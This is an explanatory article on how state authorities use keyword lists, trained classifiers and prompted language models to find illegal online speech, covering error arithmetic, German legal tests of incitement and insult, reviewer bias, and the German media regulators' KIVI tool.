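# Automated detection of illegal online speech by state authorities

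## How text classifiers search for illegal posts and how their errors add up

In automated detection of illegal online speech, public authorities such as police forces, media regulators and ministries use computer programs to find posts that may break the law. The main program is usually a text classifier, which scores how likely a piece of text is to belong to a category such as incitement to hatred. Before classifiers, staff did this work, called content monitoring, by reading posts and searching for keywords. There have been deployments, laws or experiments of this kind in Germany, Spain, Croatia, Britain, the European Union, the United States, Russia and China. The programs look for different things in each place because speech laws differ. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in Germany but lawful in the United States.

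Authorities use text classifiers because no office can read more than a small fraction of what people post. X users alone publish about 360,000 posts a minute, according to Macdonald, Mattheis and Wells in *Using AI to monitor the internet for terror content is inescapable*. Platforms use much the same technology to enforce their own rules, and much of the evidence about errors comes from them because outsiders can study a platform more easily than a police force. That evidence also applies to authorities, except that their mistakes may lead them to open a file on the person who wrote the post, while a platform's mistakes lead to the post being taken down.

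### One post, from collection to outcome

Someone who saw a riot might post, "'Torch the hostel,' he shouted, and the police just stood there." The author is describing a crime, and the post is lawful.

A program collects posts through a platform's programming interface or by copying public web pages. Somebody has to decide which accounts, groups or topics it covers. The program then compares each post with a keyword list or passes it to a classifier, which returns a score from 0 to 1. The system flags a post as possibly illegal if its score is above a threshold set by the authority. If the riot post scores 0.87, it joins a queue for review when the threshold is 0.8, but nobody at the authority looks at it when the threshold is 0.9.

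In the next step, human review, a person checks the flag before anyone acts on the post or its author. The reviewer can open the thread, see that the author was quoting someone, and close the case. If the post had been a real call to arson, the reviewer could have asked the platform to remove it, reported it to the police, or both. Cambridge Consultants' *Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* (2019), written for the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes tools that help reviewers by moving the apparently worst items to the front of the queue and blurring parts of images, so that reviewers see less of what distresses them.

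### Keyword lists, trained classifiers and prompted language models

A keyword list is the oldest method and the easiest to inspect. The program flags any post that contains a listed word or phrase. It has no information about who is speaking or why, so it flags "torch the hostel" in the riot post just as it would in a threat.

Even phrases that look unmistakable can return mostly false matches. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) searched all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022 for nine phrases that call outright for killing members of a protected group. They read all 90 matches and judged five to be genuine. The list also missed nearly all of the roughly 225,000 hateful tweets they estimate users posted that day in the eight languages they studied. They designed the list to find only the very worst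 cases, but an authority that adds words to catch more will also match more innocent posts. Cambridge Consultants noted that some users change their spelling or slang to get past such lists.

To train a classifier, people label many example posts as, say, hateful or not, and a learning program adjusts the classifier until its scores fit the labels as closely as possible. The classifier can then score posts that nobody has labelled, and it can catch a threat that contains no listed word. But it learns whatever went along with the label in the training examples, and with hate speech that is often swearing. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the chat filter on the streaming site Twitch, found that nearly 73% of the harmless messages the filter caught in one test set contained profanity.

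Tonneau and colleagues examined the tweets that the best available classifiers scored highest. In the top 0.5%, 38% of tweets were insults or profanity aimed at no protected group, which the classifiers had mistaken for hate speech. Most of the other mistakes were tweets that quoted hate speech, or whose meaning depended on context or an unusual spelling. Macdonald and colleagues point out that irony and dialect also cause errors, and that training examples become outdated as people coin new terms and argue about new events.

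The third method is to give the rule in words to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can follow written instructions. This requires no labelled examples. Tonneau and colleagues wrote a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that defined hate speech, listed five common forms of it, from threats to subtle animosity, and told the model to treat merely offensive or political posts as non-hate. The model was asked to answer with a single digit, 1 or 0, which provides no score for ranking posts or adjusting a threshold. An authority could replace the definition with a paragraph of the criminal code and change it on the day the law changes. In this test, GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hateful tweets only by flagging a great many harmless ones. How well newer models apply legal definitions is a separate question.

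Language models also misclassify posts that quote harmful words. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could distinguish using such words from mentioning them. Counter-speech, meaning posts that argue against hateful or false claims, often repeats the claim it attacks, and the models mistook such posts for hate speech or misinformation. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. News reports could be misclassified for the same reason, and so could the riot post, particularly if the model receives it without the surrounding thread.

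### How the errors add up

Recall is the share of illegal posts that the system flags. A false positive is a lawful post that the system flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of lawful posts flagged in this way. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are illegal. The base rate is the share of illegal posts among those searched. Recall and the false-positive rate describe a classifier at a given threshold, but precision also depends on the base rate, which people who quote these numbers often forget.

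Suppose a program searches 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 are illegal. With a recall of 90%, it flags 900 of the illegal posts and misses 100. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 lawful posts. Of the 10,890 flagged posts, 900 are illegal, a precision of about 8%. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.1%, the program flags 999 lawful posts and precision rises to about 47%, so slightly more than half of the flagged posts are still lawful.

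With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b, the general formula is:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

When illegal posts are rare, b is tiny, and the wrong flags outnumber the right ones unless f is about as small as b. At 90% recall, a million posts work out like this:

| Illegal posts | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Hours to read the flags, at one minute each |
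|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 182 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% | 32 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 1% | 225 | 9,998 | 2% | 170 |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% | 1,650 |

Base rates near the top of the table are realistic. Native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets for Tonneau and colleagues and found that 0.29% broke Twitter's rule on hateful conduct and 0.025% (1 in 4,000) were violent hate speech. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts violent and graphic content on Facebook at about 0.2%. These are platform categories, and the share of posts that a court would call criminal will differ by country, but one in a thousand is a sensible guess for a broad search.

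An authority can raise the base rate by choosing where to look. The last row might describe posts that users have already reported, or a forum notorious for threats. The classifier is the same as in the first row, but most of its flags are now correct. Wilde (2026) argues in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* that a law determines the base rate, and with it much of the error, by letting authorities search either suspects or everybody.

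The top two rows assume a better classifier, because they hold recall at 90% while the false-positive rate falls. Raising the threshold on an existing classifier removes correct flags along with wrong ones, and Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold in any of their eight languages that gave both high precision and high recall. The classifiers could still rank tweets, and about half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2% of scores. On a million tweets, at the measured base rate, a reviewer would therefore read 32,000 to find some 1,450 of the 2,900 hateful ones, so the worked example is optimistic about how well classifiers perform. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) quotes a practitioner who called algorithms the easiest and cheapest way to moderate at scale, and named the trade-off between precision and recall as the drawback.

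### What the machine saves in staff time

At one minute a post, reading all million posts takes about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for roughly ten people. Reading the 10,890 flagged posts takes about 180 hours, or less than five weeks' work for one person. By reading only the flagged posts, the authority misses 100 of the 1,000 illegal posts but saves about 99% of the labour.

Even that comparison understates the case for automation, because few authorities would assign ten people to a million posts. They would assign one person for a few weeks. Reading posts at random for the same 180 hours, that person would find about 11 illegal ones, compared with 900 using the classifier. Anyone who objects to automated search because of its errors has to account for this difference, since one person reading at random would miss nearly all the illegal posts.

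The estimate of one minute per post may be unreliable. Tonneau and colleagues use figures of 75 to 100 items an hour for commercial moderators, which is less than a minute each, but cases that may end in court take much longer. Anderson (2022) notes in *Chat Control or Child Protection?* that Britain's National Crime Agency needs 200 staff to triage 100,000 alerts about child abuse material a year. At that rate of 500 alerts per person, the 10,890 flags would keep about 22 people busy for a year, and the false-positive rate would affect the budget far more than the cost of the software.

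Dropping the review would also save the 180 hours, but every flag would then become an action. The authority would take down or report 9,990 lawful posts along with 900 illegal ones, about eleven lawful posts for each illegal one. Raising the threshold would not solve the problem. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a paper about scanning on people's own devices, argues in the case of child protection that without human screening, a threshold high enough to keep the volume manageable misses most of the serious cases.

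Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm one lawful post in twenty, about 500 lawful posts go forward alongside the 900. That assumption may not be too pessimistic. When trained annotators sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral for Tonneau and colleagues, their agreement score was 0.50, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement.

### Recall, accuracy and "hit rate"

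Precision is easy to check by re-reading a sample of the flagged posts. Recall is harder to measure because, as *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) stresses, somebody has to find illegal posts among those the system did not flag. Normally nobody reads those posts. In the worked example, about one in 9,900 unflagged posts is illegal, so a team would have to read some 99,000 of them to find ten misses, which is about nine times the work of reviewing all the flags.

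Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, measured the precision and recall of moderation on Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation decisions. They read 1,000 posts that the network's service had labelled as harmful or otherwise in breach of its rules, and agreed with 83.7% of the labels (the precision). They then read 1,000 posts drawn at random and found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as the service had, which means the service caught about 22% of harmful posts (the recall). The 22% is a rough estimate because a random sample of 1,000 posts contains few harmful ones, but precision alone doesn't measure how many harmful posts a service misses.

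Stratified sampling reduces the number of posts people must read to estimate recall, the share of illegal posts a system finds. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) proposes sorting posts into bands by classifier score, reading a sample from each band, and weighting the results by the size of the band. Confirmed public reports of illegal posts that the system missed also set an upper limit on its recall. In an illustration by Agarwal and colleagues, a platform with a million removals and 140,000 confirmed misses cannot have a recall above about 88%, whatever figure it publishes.

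Accuracy is the least useful measure. Taken literally, it is the share of all decisions that are correct. The program in the worked example, at the 1% rate, scores 99.0%, while a program that flags nothing scores 99.9%. For this reason Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should read the EU Digital Services Act's requirement that platforms report "accuracy" as a requirement to report precision and recall. The EU's reporting template now names all three, but it still leaves accuracy undefined, according to Agarwal and colleagues. A platform may compute it from complaints, as the share of decisions that it did not reverse, and can then improve the figure by granting fewer complaints.

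An authority could truthfully describe the system in the worked example as having a hit rate of 90%, a hit rate of 8%, an accuracy of 99% or an error rate of 1%. "Hit rate" has no fixed meaning, and an authority may use it in a press release to mean recall, precision, or the share of flags that ended in a police report. In a single sentence, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the company's mistaken removals as about one in ten of all removals and as less than one in a thousand of all the pieces of content users produced. Meta's *Precision* (2025), the page on which the company explains the measure, mistakenly describes the 98% of removals that were correct as the incorrect ones.

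Confusing the share of flags that are wrong with the share of innocent messages that get flagged (the false-positive rate) can greatly change a policy estimate. Anderson describes a discussion paper in which the European Commission assumed 10% false positives from scanning messages. The Commission took 10% of an expected million genuine finds and got 100,000 false alarms. Anderson took 10% of all messages sent in the EU, ten billion a day, and got a billion false alarms daily. The Commission's figure is right if it meant that about a tenth of the flags would be wrong, but Anderson's is right if it meant a false-positive rate.

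### What a wrong flag does to people

The mildest harm is the removal of a lawful post, which lawyers call over-blocking. Wei and colleagues treat every instance as an individual violation of freedom of expression. The platform can restore the post, but a remark in a political argument contributes little if it reappears two weeks later.

A wrong flag can also put a person under investigation. Wilde reports that specialist prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open around 2,300 investigations in 2024 after concluding that the people referred to them had done nothing wrong. Criminals had hijacked accounts and posted child abuse material from them, so automated detection found real abuse material but pointed to the wrong people. Human review caught these errors, but a prosecutor had to read every referral before dropping it. Human review failed in Operation Ore,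 an earlier British investigation into people who appeared to have paid for abuse images. Many of the suspects were victims of card fraud. Courts wrongly convicted a number of them, and at least one innocent man killed himself, according to Anderson. Neither case involved a text classifier, but in both, as with a text flag, officials had to connect an automated or documentary match to a person.

Even after a reviewer dismisses the flag on the riot post, the post, the author's name and the score may stay in a database, where the next official to look the author up will find them. The author probably never hears of it. Platform users can appeal, and the number of successful appeals sets a minimum on the number of wrongful removals. Agarwal and colleagues propose using this minimum to test platforms' figures. An authority that notifies nobody gets no appeals, so it loses this check on its own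 work.

Some people who are never flagged will also hold back legal posts if they know that the state searches posts and cannot tell which ones it treats as illegal. This chilling effect can occur even when the classifier is accurate, and it is hard to measure because it consists of posts that nobody writes.

Missed posts also harm people. Tonneau and colleagues sampled one day of tweets and found that 80% of the hateful ones were still online five months later, including open calls to kill members of ethnic groups.

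### Public posts and private messages

An official who reads a public post sees only what anyone can see. Officials can learn more by systematically collecting one person's posts over five years than by reading any single post, but the author did choose to publish them.

Searching private messages requires a program to process everyone's messages, including those of people under no suspicion. EDRi (2023), a network of European digital-rights groups, calls this reading by automated means. It says that end-to-end encryption, which lets only sender and recipient see a message, would have to be deliberately undermined to allow such a search. Anderson regards scanning private texts for forbidden speech as bulk interception, contrary to established human-rights law. He also doubts that it can work, because error rates are hard to reduce much below 5 to 10% using text alone, while a filter on messaging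 traffic needs a false-positive rate of 0.01% to be deployable. Part of the difficulty is that the messages an abuser sends to win a child's trust can closely resemble chats between relatives or between teenagers starting a relationship, according to the Max Planck Society's *More monitoring, but not more protection*.

Critics also predicted a flood of false alarms when companies began to scan images, but it never came, according to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response*, which adds that many detection systems strike a workable balance between safety and false alarms. This reply is strongest for images that analysts have already identified, a distinction Wilde insists on. For these images, the program compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list, and testers can measure its errors against known material. No such list exists for a new message from a stranger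 to a child, so the program has to classify it, with the errors that brings.

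## Can a model tell illegal speech from lawful speech?

Most researchers train hate-speech classifiers on posts that people have labelled hateful, offensive or toxic. An authority needs to find the posts a court would punish, which are far fewer. In *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020) applied the European Union's law on incitement to 425 tweets that earlier researchers had marked as abusive or insulting, and found that fewer than 1% were punishable. A program that detects abuse accurately can therefore still flag mostly lawful speech.

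### What a court has to find

Section 130 of the German Criminal Code makes incitement to hatred punishable by three months to five years in prison. Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, breaks the first variant of the offence into three elements, and a court must find all of them:

- a protected target, meaning a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, a section of the population, or a person attacked for belonging to one of these
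- a type of attack, either inciting hatred or calling for violent or arbitrary measures
- a public effect, meaning that the post is suited to disturbing the public peace

German courts read "inciting" narrowly. The words must be capable of creating or deepening hostility towards a group, and the author must intend that. It is not enough that the author rejects or despises the group. The courts also weigh the right to free expression.

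Suppose someone posts, "I can't stand Belgians. Rude and lazy, the lot of them." Belgians are a national group, so the post has a protected target. Many readers would call it hateful, and a platform might remove it under its own rules. But section 130 does not apply, because the author only expresses contempt and doesn't urge anyone to do anything, so the post lacks the required attack. "Drive the Belgians out of their homes" would be a call for violent measures, and the court would go on to consider its public effect. A classifier trained to detect hatefulness could easily give both posts a high score.

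The public effect can depend on facts outside the post. Von Cossel discusses a test post that calls for ethnic Germans, referred to by a slang name, to be wiped out. The post has a protected target and a call for violence, but von Cossel concludes that it is not incitement under this variant because the majority population in Germany faces no realistic threat of exclusion. Von Cossel presents this as a contested boundary case. A reader or a program would need the legal commentary to reach that conclusion.

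Whether a post is illegal also depends on the country. A 2008 EU framework decision sets a minimum that every member state must punish, and Zufall and colleagues note that it does not cover attacks on "foreigners" or "refugees" in general. German law can cover such attacks, because refugees may count as a section of the population. Foreigners and migrants were the most frequent target in the posts Zufall and colleagues collected, so a classifier trained on German verdicts would make many mistakes in a country that kept to the EU minimum.

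### How far lawyers and lay readers agree

A legal classifier is scored by how well it agrees with human labels, so the score means little if the people who could have supplied the labels disagree. To measure agreement, Zufall and colleagues asked prosecutors from a German cybercrime centre to judge 156 posts under section 130. Volunteers invented the posts, because prosecutors would have to open an investigation into any real post they thought punishable. The prosecutors agreed closely with one another, but lay readers who had only the text of the law agreed very little. Lay readers agreed better, both with one another and with the prosecutors, when they instead answered a series of yes-or-no questions about the targeted group and the attack, and the researchers derived the verdict from their answers.

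The second stage was less encouraging. Two paid lay annotators answered the questions for about 1,000 posts, drawn from court cases, an anti-hate initiative, older tweet collections and the invented set, and a lawyer labelled 101 of them. On whether a post was punishable, the annotators' agreement score with each other was 0.33, where 0 is chance, and their scores with the lawyer were 0.43 and 0.37. Agreement was higher on whether a post had a target group (0.52 to 0.70) and much lower on whether it incited hatred, where one annotator's agreement with the lawyer was 0.00. That last figure is unreliable because only 14 posts in the collection counted as inciting hatred, but "incites hatred" is also the vaguest phrase in the offence.

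This limits what any test on such data can show. A model that reproduced the lawyer's verdicts exactly would get only a mediocre score against either lay annotator's labels. Labels from prosecutors would be better, but prosecutors' time is scarce. In *A Novel Dataset for Classifying German Hate Speech Comments with Criminal Relevance* (Kums and colleagues, 2025), prosecutors sorted 351 comments into groups of offences, and trained students labelled the other 839. Clear examples of illegal speech are scarce too. For *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023), legal experts labelled posts against eleven possible definitions, then wrote extra examples because real ones were hard to find.

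### Tests on incitement to hatred

Zufall and colleagues trained a German version of BERT, a small language model of the generation before chatbots, on their collection, which contained 40 punishable posts. Its precision was 0.69 and its recall 0.28, so it missed nearly three-quarters of the punishable posts. When they trained separate models for the group and the attack and combined the outputs by rule, precision fell to 0.41 and recall rose to 0.43. The first model's mistakes correspond to the elements of the offence. It flagged a post that repeated "deport" without naming any group, and one that attacked gay men, whom the EU minimum does not protect. It missed a rhyme about building an underground railway to Auschwitz.

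A large language model can be given the law in its prompt, which might help it recognise illegal speech. *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?* (Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall, 2025) tested this on 150 posts from the same collection. According to *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026), some prompts gave only the title of section 130, leaving the model to rely on its training. Others gave the statute word for word or in simplified form, and the most detailed ones split the offence into separate questions. The models did better with the more abstract prompts than with the concrete ones. With every kind of prompt, they did much worse than legal experts and barely matched lay readers who used the questions. Those lay readers agreed only loosely with a lawyer, so matching them is a low standard, though the sample of 150 posts was also small.

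Von Cossel used the full collection to test a different way of giving a language model the law. A legal researcher drew the offence as a tree of elements joined by "and" and "or", which took seven or eight hours, including refinement on about 50 other posts. The model is given a short note on how courts interpret each element and answers yes or no for one element at a time. An ordinary program then combines the answers. The method belongs to the Rulemapping Group, with which von Cossel is affiliated, so an independent test would be useful.

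The tree was compared with two kinds of plain prompt. One only asked whether the post was punishable under section 130(1). The other contained the statute, definitions of every element and an instruction to work through them in order. On the 868 posts about which both lay annotators agreed, six models with plain prompts had a precision of 0.28 to 0.49, and most caught nearly all the punishable posts. With the tree, the three best models had a precision of 0.80 to 0.86 and a recall of 0.82 to 0.89. Adding the definitions to the prompt did not reliably improve precision. The long prompt contained much the same law as the tree, but it could not force the model's final answer to follow from its answers on the elements.

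Some errors that models made with the plain prompts matter less to an authority than they do in a benchmark. Most of these models flagged Holocaust denial, which is a crime under a different paragraph of section 130 from the one in the prompt. A police force looking for any illegal post would want those flags, but the models also wrongly flagged posts that merely mentioned Holocaust denial.

The tree also has weaknesses that the headline figures don't show. Leaving out the 132 posts on which the lay annotators disagreed removed many of the hard cases. On 102 posts labelled by an expert, the best precision with the tree was 0.62, and only nine of those posts were punishable, so one error more or less would change the figures noticeably. A single wrong "no" on a required element also clears a post. With the tree, GPT-5 mini flagged so few posts that it caught 14% of the punishable ones in the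 larger set and none of the nine in the expert's, although it caught all nine with either plain prompt.

Even with the good result, most flags would be wrong when illegal posts are rare. On the expert's posts, GPT-4o with the tree flagged eight of the nine punishable posts and five of the 93 lawful ones, a false-positive rate of 5.4%. In the worked example of a million posts with 1,000 illegal ones, that rate would produce about 53,700 wrong flags alongside some 890 correct ones. With the long prompt, GPT-4o flagged 22 of the 93 lawful posts, which would mean about 236,000 wrong flags. These figures are pessimistic for a broad search, because most of the lawful posts in the test were abusive or about touchy subjects, and ordinary posts are easier to clear. They are more realistic for an authority that searches forums where insults are common.

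### Newer models and the law on insult

Three of the six models von Cossel tested, GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek V3, date from 2024. Gnadt and colleagues ran their tests more recently and included GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, though OpenAI has since released stronger ones. Two of the three researchers on Gnadt's team work at ZITiS, the German agency that develops technology for the security services, so their work also gives some idea of what a state body thinks of the tools.

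They tested insult and defamation, sections 185 to 187 of the Criminal Code, on 3,263 German tweets, of which about 13% were labelled as offences. The labels come from a scheme of six yes-or-no decisions:

1. Does the tweet target a living person or a specific group?
2. Is it disparaging?
3. Is it a claim of fact or an opinion?
4. If it is an opinion, is it a taboo-breaking insult that serves only to defame?
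5. Does it contribute to a debate of public interest?
6. Does it go beyond plausible criticism, mainly to offend?

If the tweet makes a claim of fact, the assessment stops at the third step, because a court would have to take evidence on whether the claim is true. Someone who posts that a named shopkeeper sells stolen bicycles may have committed defamation or may be telling the truth, and analysing the wording cannot show which. The researchers resolved such undecided steps in the poster's favour.

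Google's Gemma-4 26B was the best of the models that people can download and run themselves, but more than half of its flags were wrong (precision 0.445) and it missed about a quarter of the offences (recall 0.74). The best set-ups of the other three downloadable models missed between 26% and 57%. A simple program that copied the label of the most similar earlier tweet missed 64%, but it beat most runs of the smaller language models on the researchers' main score. The researchers suspect that the tweets are so alike that shared words reveal the label, a shortcut that would probably fail on new material.

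That main score, macro-F1, is the average of two scores, one for the illegal tweets and one for the lawful ones, each combining precision and recall. GPT-5.5 scored 0.440 when the prompt gave only the section numbers and titles, while a program that called every tweet lawful would have scored about 0.47. When the prompt posed the six decisions as separate questions and included similar labelled tweets as examples, GPT-5.5 scored 0.716, close to the best Gemma result of 0.733. So more detailed law helped here, the opposite of what Ludwig and colleagues found for incitement. The two studies covered different offences and used different models, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. Gnadt and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered their scores most on this kind of problem.

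| Test | Offence | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zufall and colleagues | Incitement | Small German model, trained | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| von Cossel | Incitement | GPT-4o, long prompt | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| von Cossel | Incitement | GPT-4o, element by element | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| von Cossel | Incitement | GPT-5 mini, element by element | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Gnadt and colleagues | Insult and defamation | Gemma-4 26B, prompted | 0.45 | 0.74 |
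| Gnadt and colleagues | Insult and defamation | Small Gemma-4, trained | 0.70 | 0.43 |

The last two rows show a trade-off for authorities. Training a small model on labelled tweets made its flags more reliable, but it missed more than half of the offences. Gnadt and colleagues would use the prompted models to sort posts for human review, where missing an offence is worse than spending a minute on a lawful post. They advise against letting any of the models act alone.

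*Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) reports the strongest result on these tweets. Its system, which won the competition for which the data was prepared, classifies each tweet by a majority vote of nine trained models. It scored a macro-F1 of 0.83 on 577 unseen tweets, against 0.74 for the best entry by Gnadt and colleagues. Training beat prompting for every model Steigerwald's team tried. The team scored lower (0.72) at telling sharp criticism of the government from illegal agitation against the democratic order, and lowest (0.55) at separating kinds of violent speech, such as threats, support and glorification.

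Run one after another, the nine models take 6 to 13 seconds per tweet, or 70 to 150 days for a million. An authority could spread the work over many machines or use a faster filter first. A harder problem is that all the tweets in the study come from one right-wing extremist network. Steigerwald and colleagues warn that their system would need fresh testing before use on another platform, in another language or under another legal system.

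Models also don't always err in the same direction. Plain prompts led to over-flagging in von Cossel's test, and the models that Gnadt and colleagues prompted also over-flagged. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024) tested six language models on prosecutable hate speech and found them reluctant to call a post prosecutable. The models also tended to ignore the legal text they received and rely on what they had learned in training. An authority therefore can't assume that a new model will fail in the same way as the previous one.

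German prosecutors usually pursue insult and defamation only if the victim files a complaint, so automated detection of a case that nobody has complained about rarely leads to prosecution. They must, however, pursue incitement to hatred even without a complaint.

### One post, several verdicts

Two authorities could apply the same law to the same post and get different results if they used different software. In 2025, Fasching and Lelkes of the University of Pennsylvania compared seven systems, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. According to the Dominican Republic Post's reprint of an Al Jazeera article, *Why do AI models struggle with online hate speech detection?* (2026), Mistral's moderation tool gave many statements a score close to 1 whichever group they attacked. OpenAI's gave much lower scores in many categories, sometimes less than half of another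 system's.

Some of the differences between tools are easy to correct. If one tool's 0.4 means the same as another's 0.9, an authority can set a different threshold for each. But Fasching and Lelkes also found that the gaps between systems varied with the group under attack, and a single threshold per tool cannot correct for that. A tool might be strict about insults to one religion and lax about insults to another, and whoever chose the supplier would have unknowingly chosen that difference. *xList-Hate* (2026) likewise reports, from a review of earlier research, that large language models often disagree markedly about the same content.

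### Dialect, ethnicity and language

Classifiers also make more errors on some people's posts than on others'. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues showed that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The classifiers learned this bias from human labellers, who had marked harmless phrases in the dialect as offensive.

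Large language models learn from far more text, but they can still judge the same statement differently depending on the speaker's apparent ethnicity. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) tested four models by adding signs of the speaker's ethnicity to English statements, some explicit and some implicit, such as dialect. The models' verdicts sometimes flipped even though the rest of the statement was unchanged. How often this happened depended on the model's size, the kind of sign and the ethnicity. If police used such a system, two people who made the same remark could be treated differently.

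Some languages have almost no detection tools. When Tonneau and colleagues looked for public hate-speech classifiers to test, they found five for English, one each for Indonesian, Portuguese and Turkish, and none for Kenya. A general language model can be used instead, but people still have to label posts in the language concerned to measure how often it is wrong.

Researchers often don't check for these failures. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025. Only 17 of the studies (30.4%) dealt fully with implicit hate, which people express through sarcasm, stereotypes or coded terms. Only 20 (35.7%) fully reported a test for bias, though studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report one. An authority that relies on published scores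 will therefore often not know whose posts the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier catches crude insults but misses carefully worded ones, it will mostly flag people who use crude language.

### What reviewers do with a machine's label

The authorities' assurances about these errors all depend on the reviewer noticing when the machine is wrong. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested something close to this with 450 people in Germany, recruited online. Each read a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal under German law, and reported the illegal ones by choosing the provision that the post broke. A third of the participants had no help. Another third saw one provision highlighted, with a short reason. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. For everyone who had help, the machine was right about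 one of the illegal posts and, by design, wrong about the other.

When the highlighted label was right, 86.7% of people chose the correct provision, compared with 46% when it was wrong. People who saw arguments for and against were correct 82% of the time when the machine was right and 74% when it was wrong, even though the wrong provision came with the stronger arguments. Plausible mistakes misled people most, such as labeling incitement to hatred as public incitement to crime. People more often noticed the error when the label had nothing to do with the post.

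By these figures, people make fewer mistakes overall with the arguments than with the label if the machine is wrong about more than roughly one post in seven. If it is wrong less often, the label does slightly better, although the gap of under five points when the machine was right could be due to chance. Every prompted model that Gnadt and colleagues tested was wrong on more than half of its flags. Although those errors were about whether a tweet was illegal, not which law it broke, an authority with such a tool would still have good reason to hide the label until the reviewer had decided.

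The participants were members of the public. A trained reviewer who knows the criminal code might be better at resisting a bad label, but a reviewer with a queue of thousands of posts has less time than the participants had. Sekwenz and colleagues also excluded from the analysis people who reported harmless posts, so the results do not measure how often a wrong flag persuades someone that a lawful post is illegal, which is the error that matters most to the post's author.

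Decisions also take longer when the arguments are shown. When the machine was right, the median decision took 236 seconds with arguments and 204 with a label. Over the 10,890 flags in the worked example, the extra 32 seconds per flag would add about 97 hours of work.

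## Germany: the media regulators' search tool KIVI

Germany's 14 state media authorities supervise private broadcasters and online media. They are public bodies that work independently of the state governments. Since spring 2022, all of them have searched the internet with a tool called KIVI, which shows reviewers the suspected type of violation before they open a post. The name combines KI, German for AI, with *vigilare*, Latin for "to be watchful". The authority in North Rhine-Westphalia, the Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, led the development. According to its 2022 fact sheet, it has 110 employees and is funded by a fixed share of the broadcasting fee.

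### From a feasibility study to 10,000 pages a day

In 2019 the Media Authority of North Rhine-Westphalia commissioned a study of how digital tools could help it regulate media, and in 2020 the Berlin company Condat AG began building KIVI. The authority's *How We Use Artificial Intelligence to Combat Hate Speech* reports that a prototype was ready within half a year. Condat then added channels one by one, including Twitter, YouTube, Telegram and the Russian network VK. KIVI now searches more than 10,000 public profiles and websites a day.

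The authorities wanted the tool because of the volume of posts. Matthias Henke, who works for Lower Saxony's media authority, told a parliamentary committee in April 2024 that users upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, far more than staff could check. According to the minutes, the Niedersächsischer Landtag's *Niederschrift über die 11* (2024), regulators look for hate speech because they enforce a treaty between the German states that protects minors from harmful media, and many hate crimes, including incitement to hatred, also violate that treaty. Prosecutors can punish the author, but only the media authorities can use media law to have the post taken down.

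### What happens to a find

KIVI loads pages and copies whatever is visible, a technique called scraping. It has no special access to the platforms. The main search uses more than 1,200 keywords, which either are violations in themselves or often appear alongside violations. Machine-learning models then examine the text, images, video and sound that the search finds and sort anything suspicious into categories: symbols of banned organisations, incitement to hatred and Holocaust denial, violence, pornography, self-harm, and the glorification of drugs and alcohol. If a page looks suspicious, the tool also follows the links on it. The Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein's *Vorbereitung eines Neunten Staatsvertrags zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026), a letter from that state's government to its parliament, compares this to a snowball.

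In the main search, the models only examine content found by keyword. They will probably never process a post that incites hatred without using a listed word, unless a suspicious page links to it or an employee searches by hand. A longer keyword list would bring more of these posts to the models, whereas improving the models themselves would not.

A history teacher might post a photograph of a Nazi rally for a lesson, while someone else posts a selfie in front of a swastika flag with the caption "soon again". KIVI could flag both as symbols of a banned organisation. The previews may be blurred, because staff can choose which kinds of content to hide at first, mainly to reduce the strain of looking at violence all day. An employee would open both posts and dismiss the teacher's photograph, because German law allows such symbols in teaching. The selfie would go to the legal team, and the authority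 would take steps against its author only after that.

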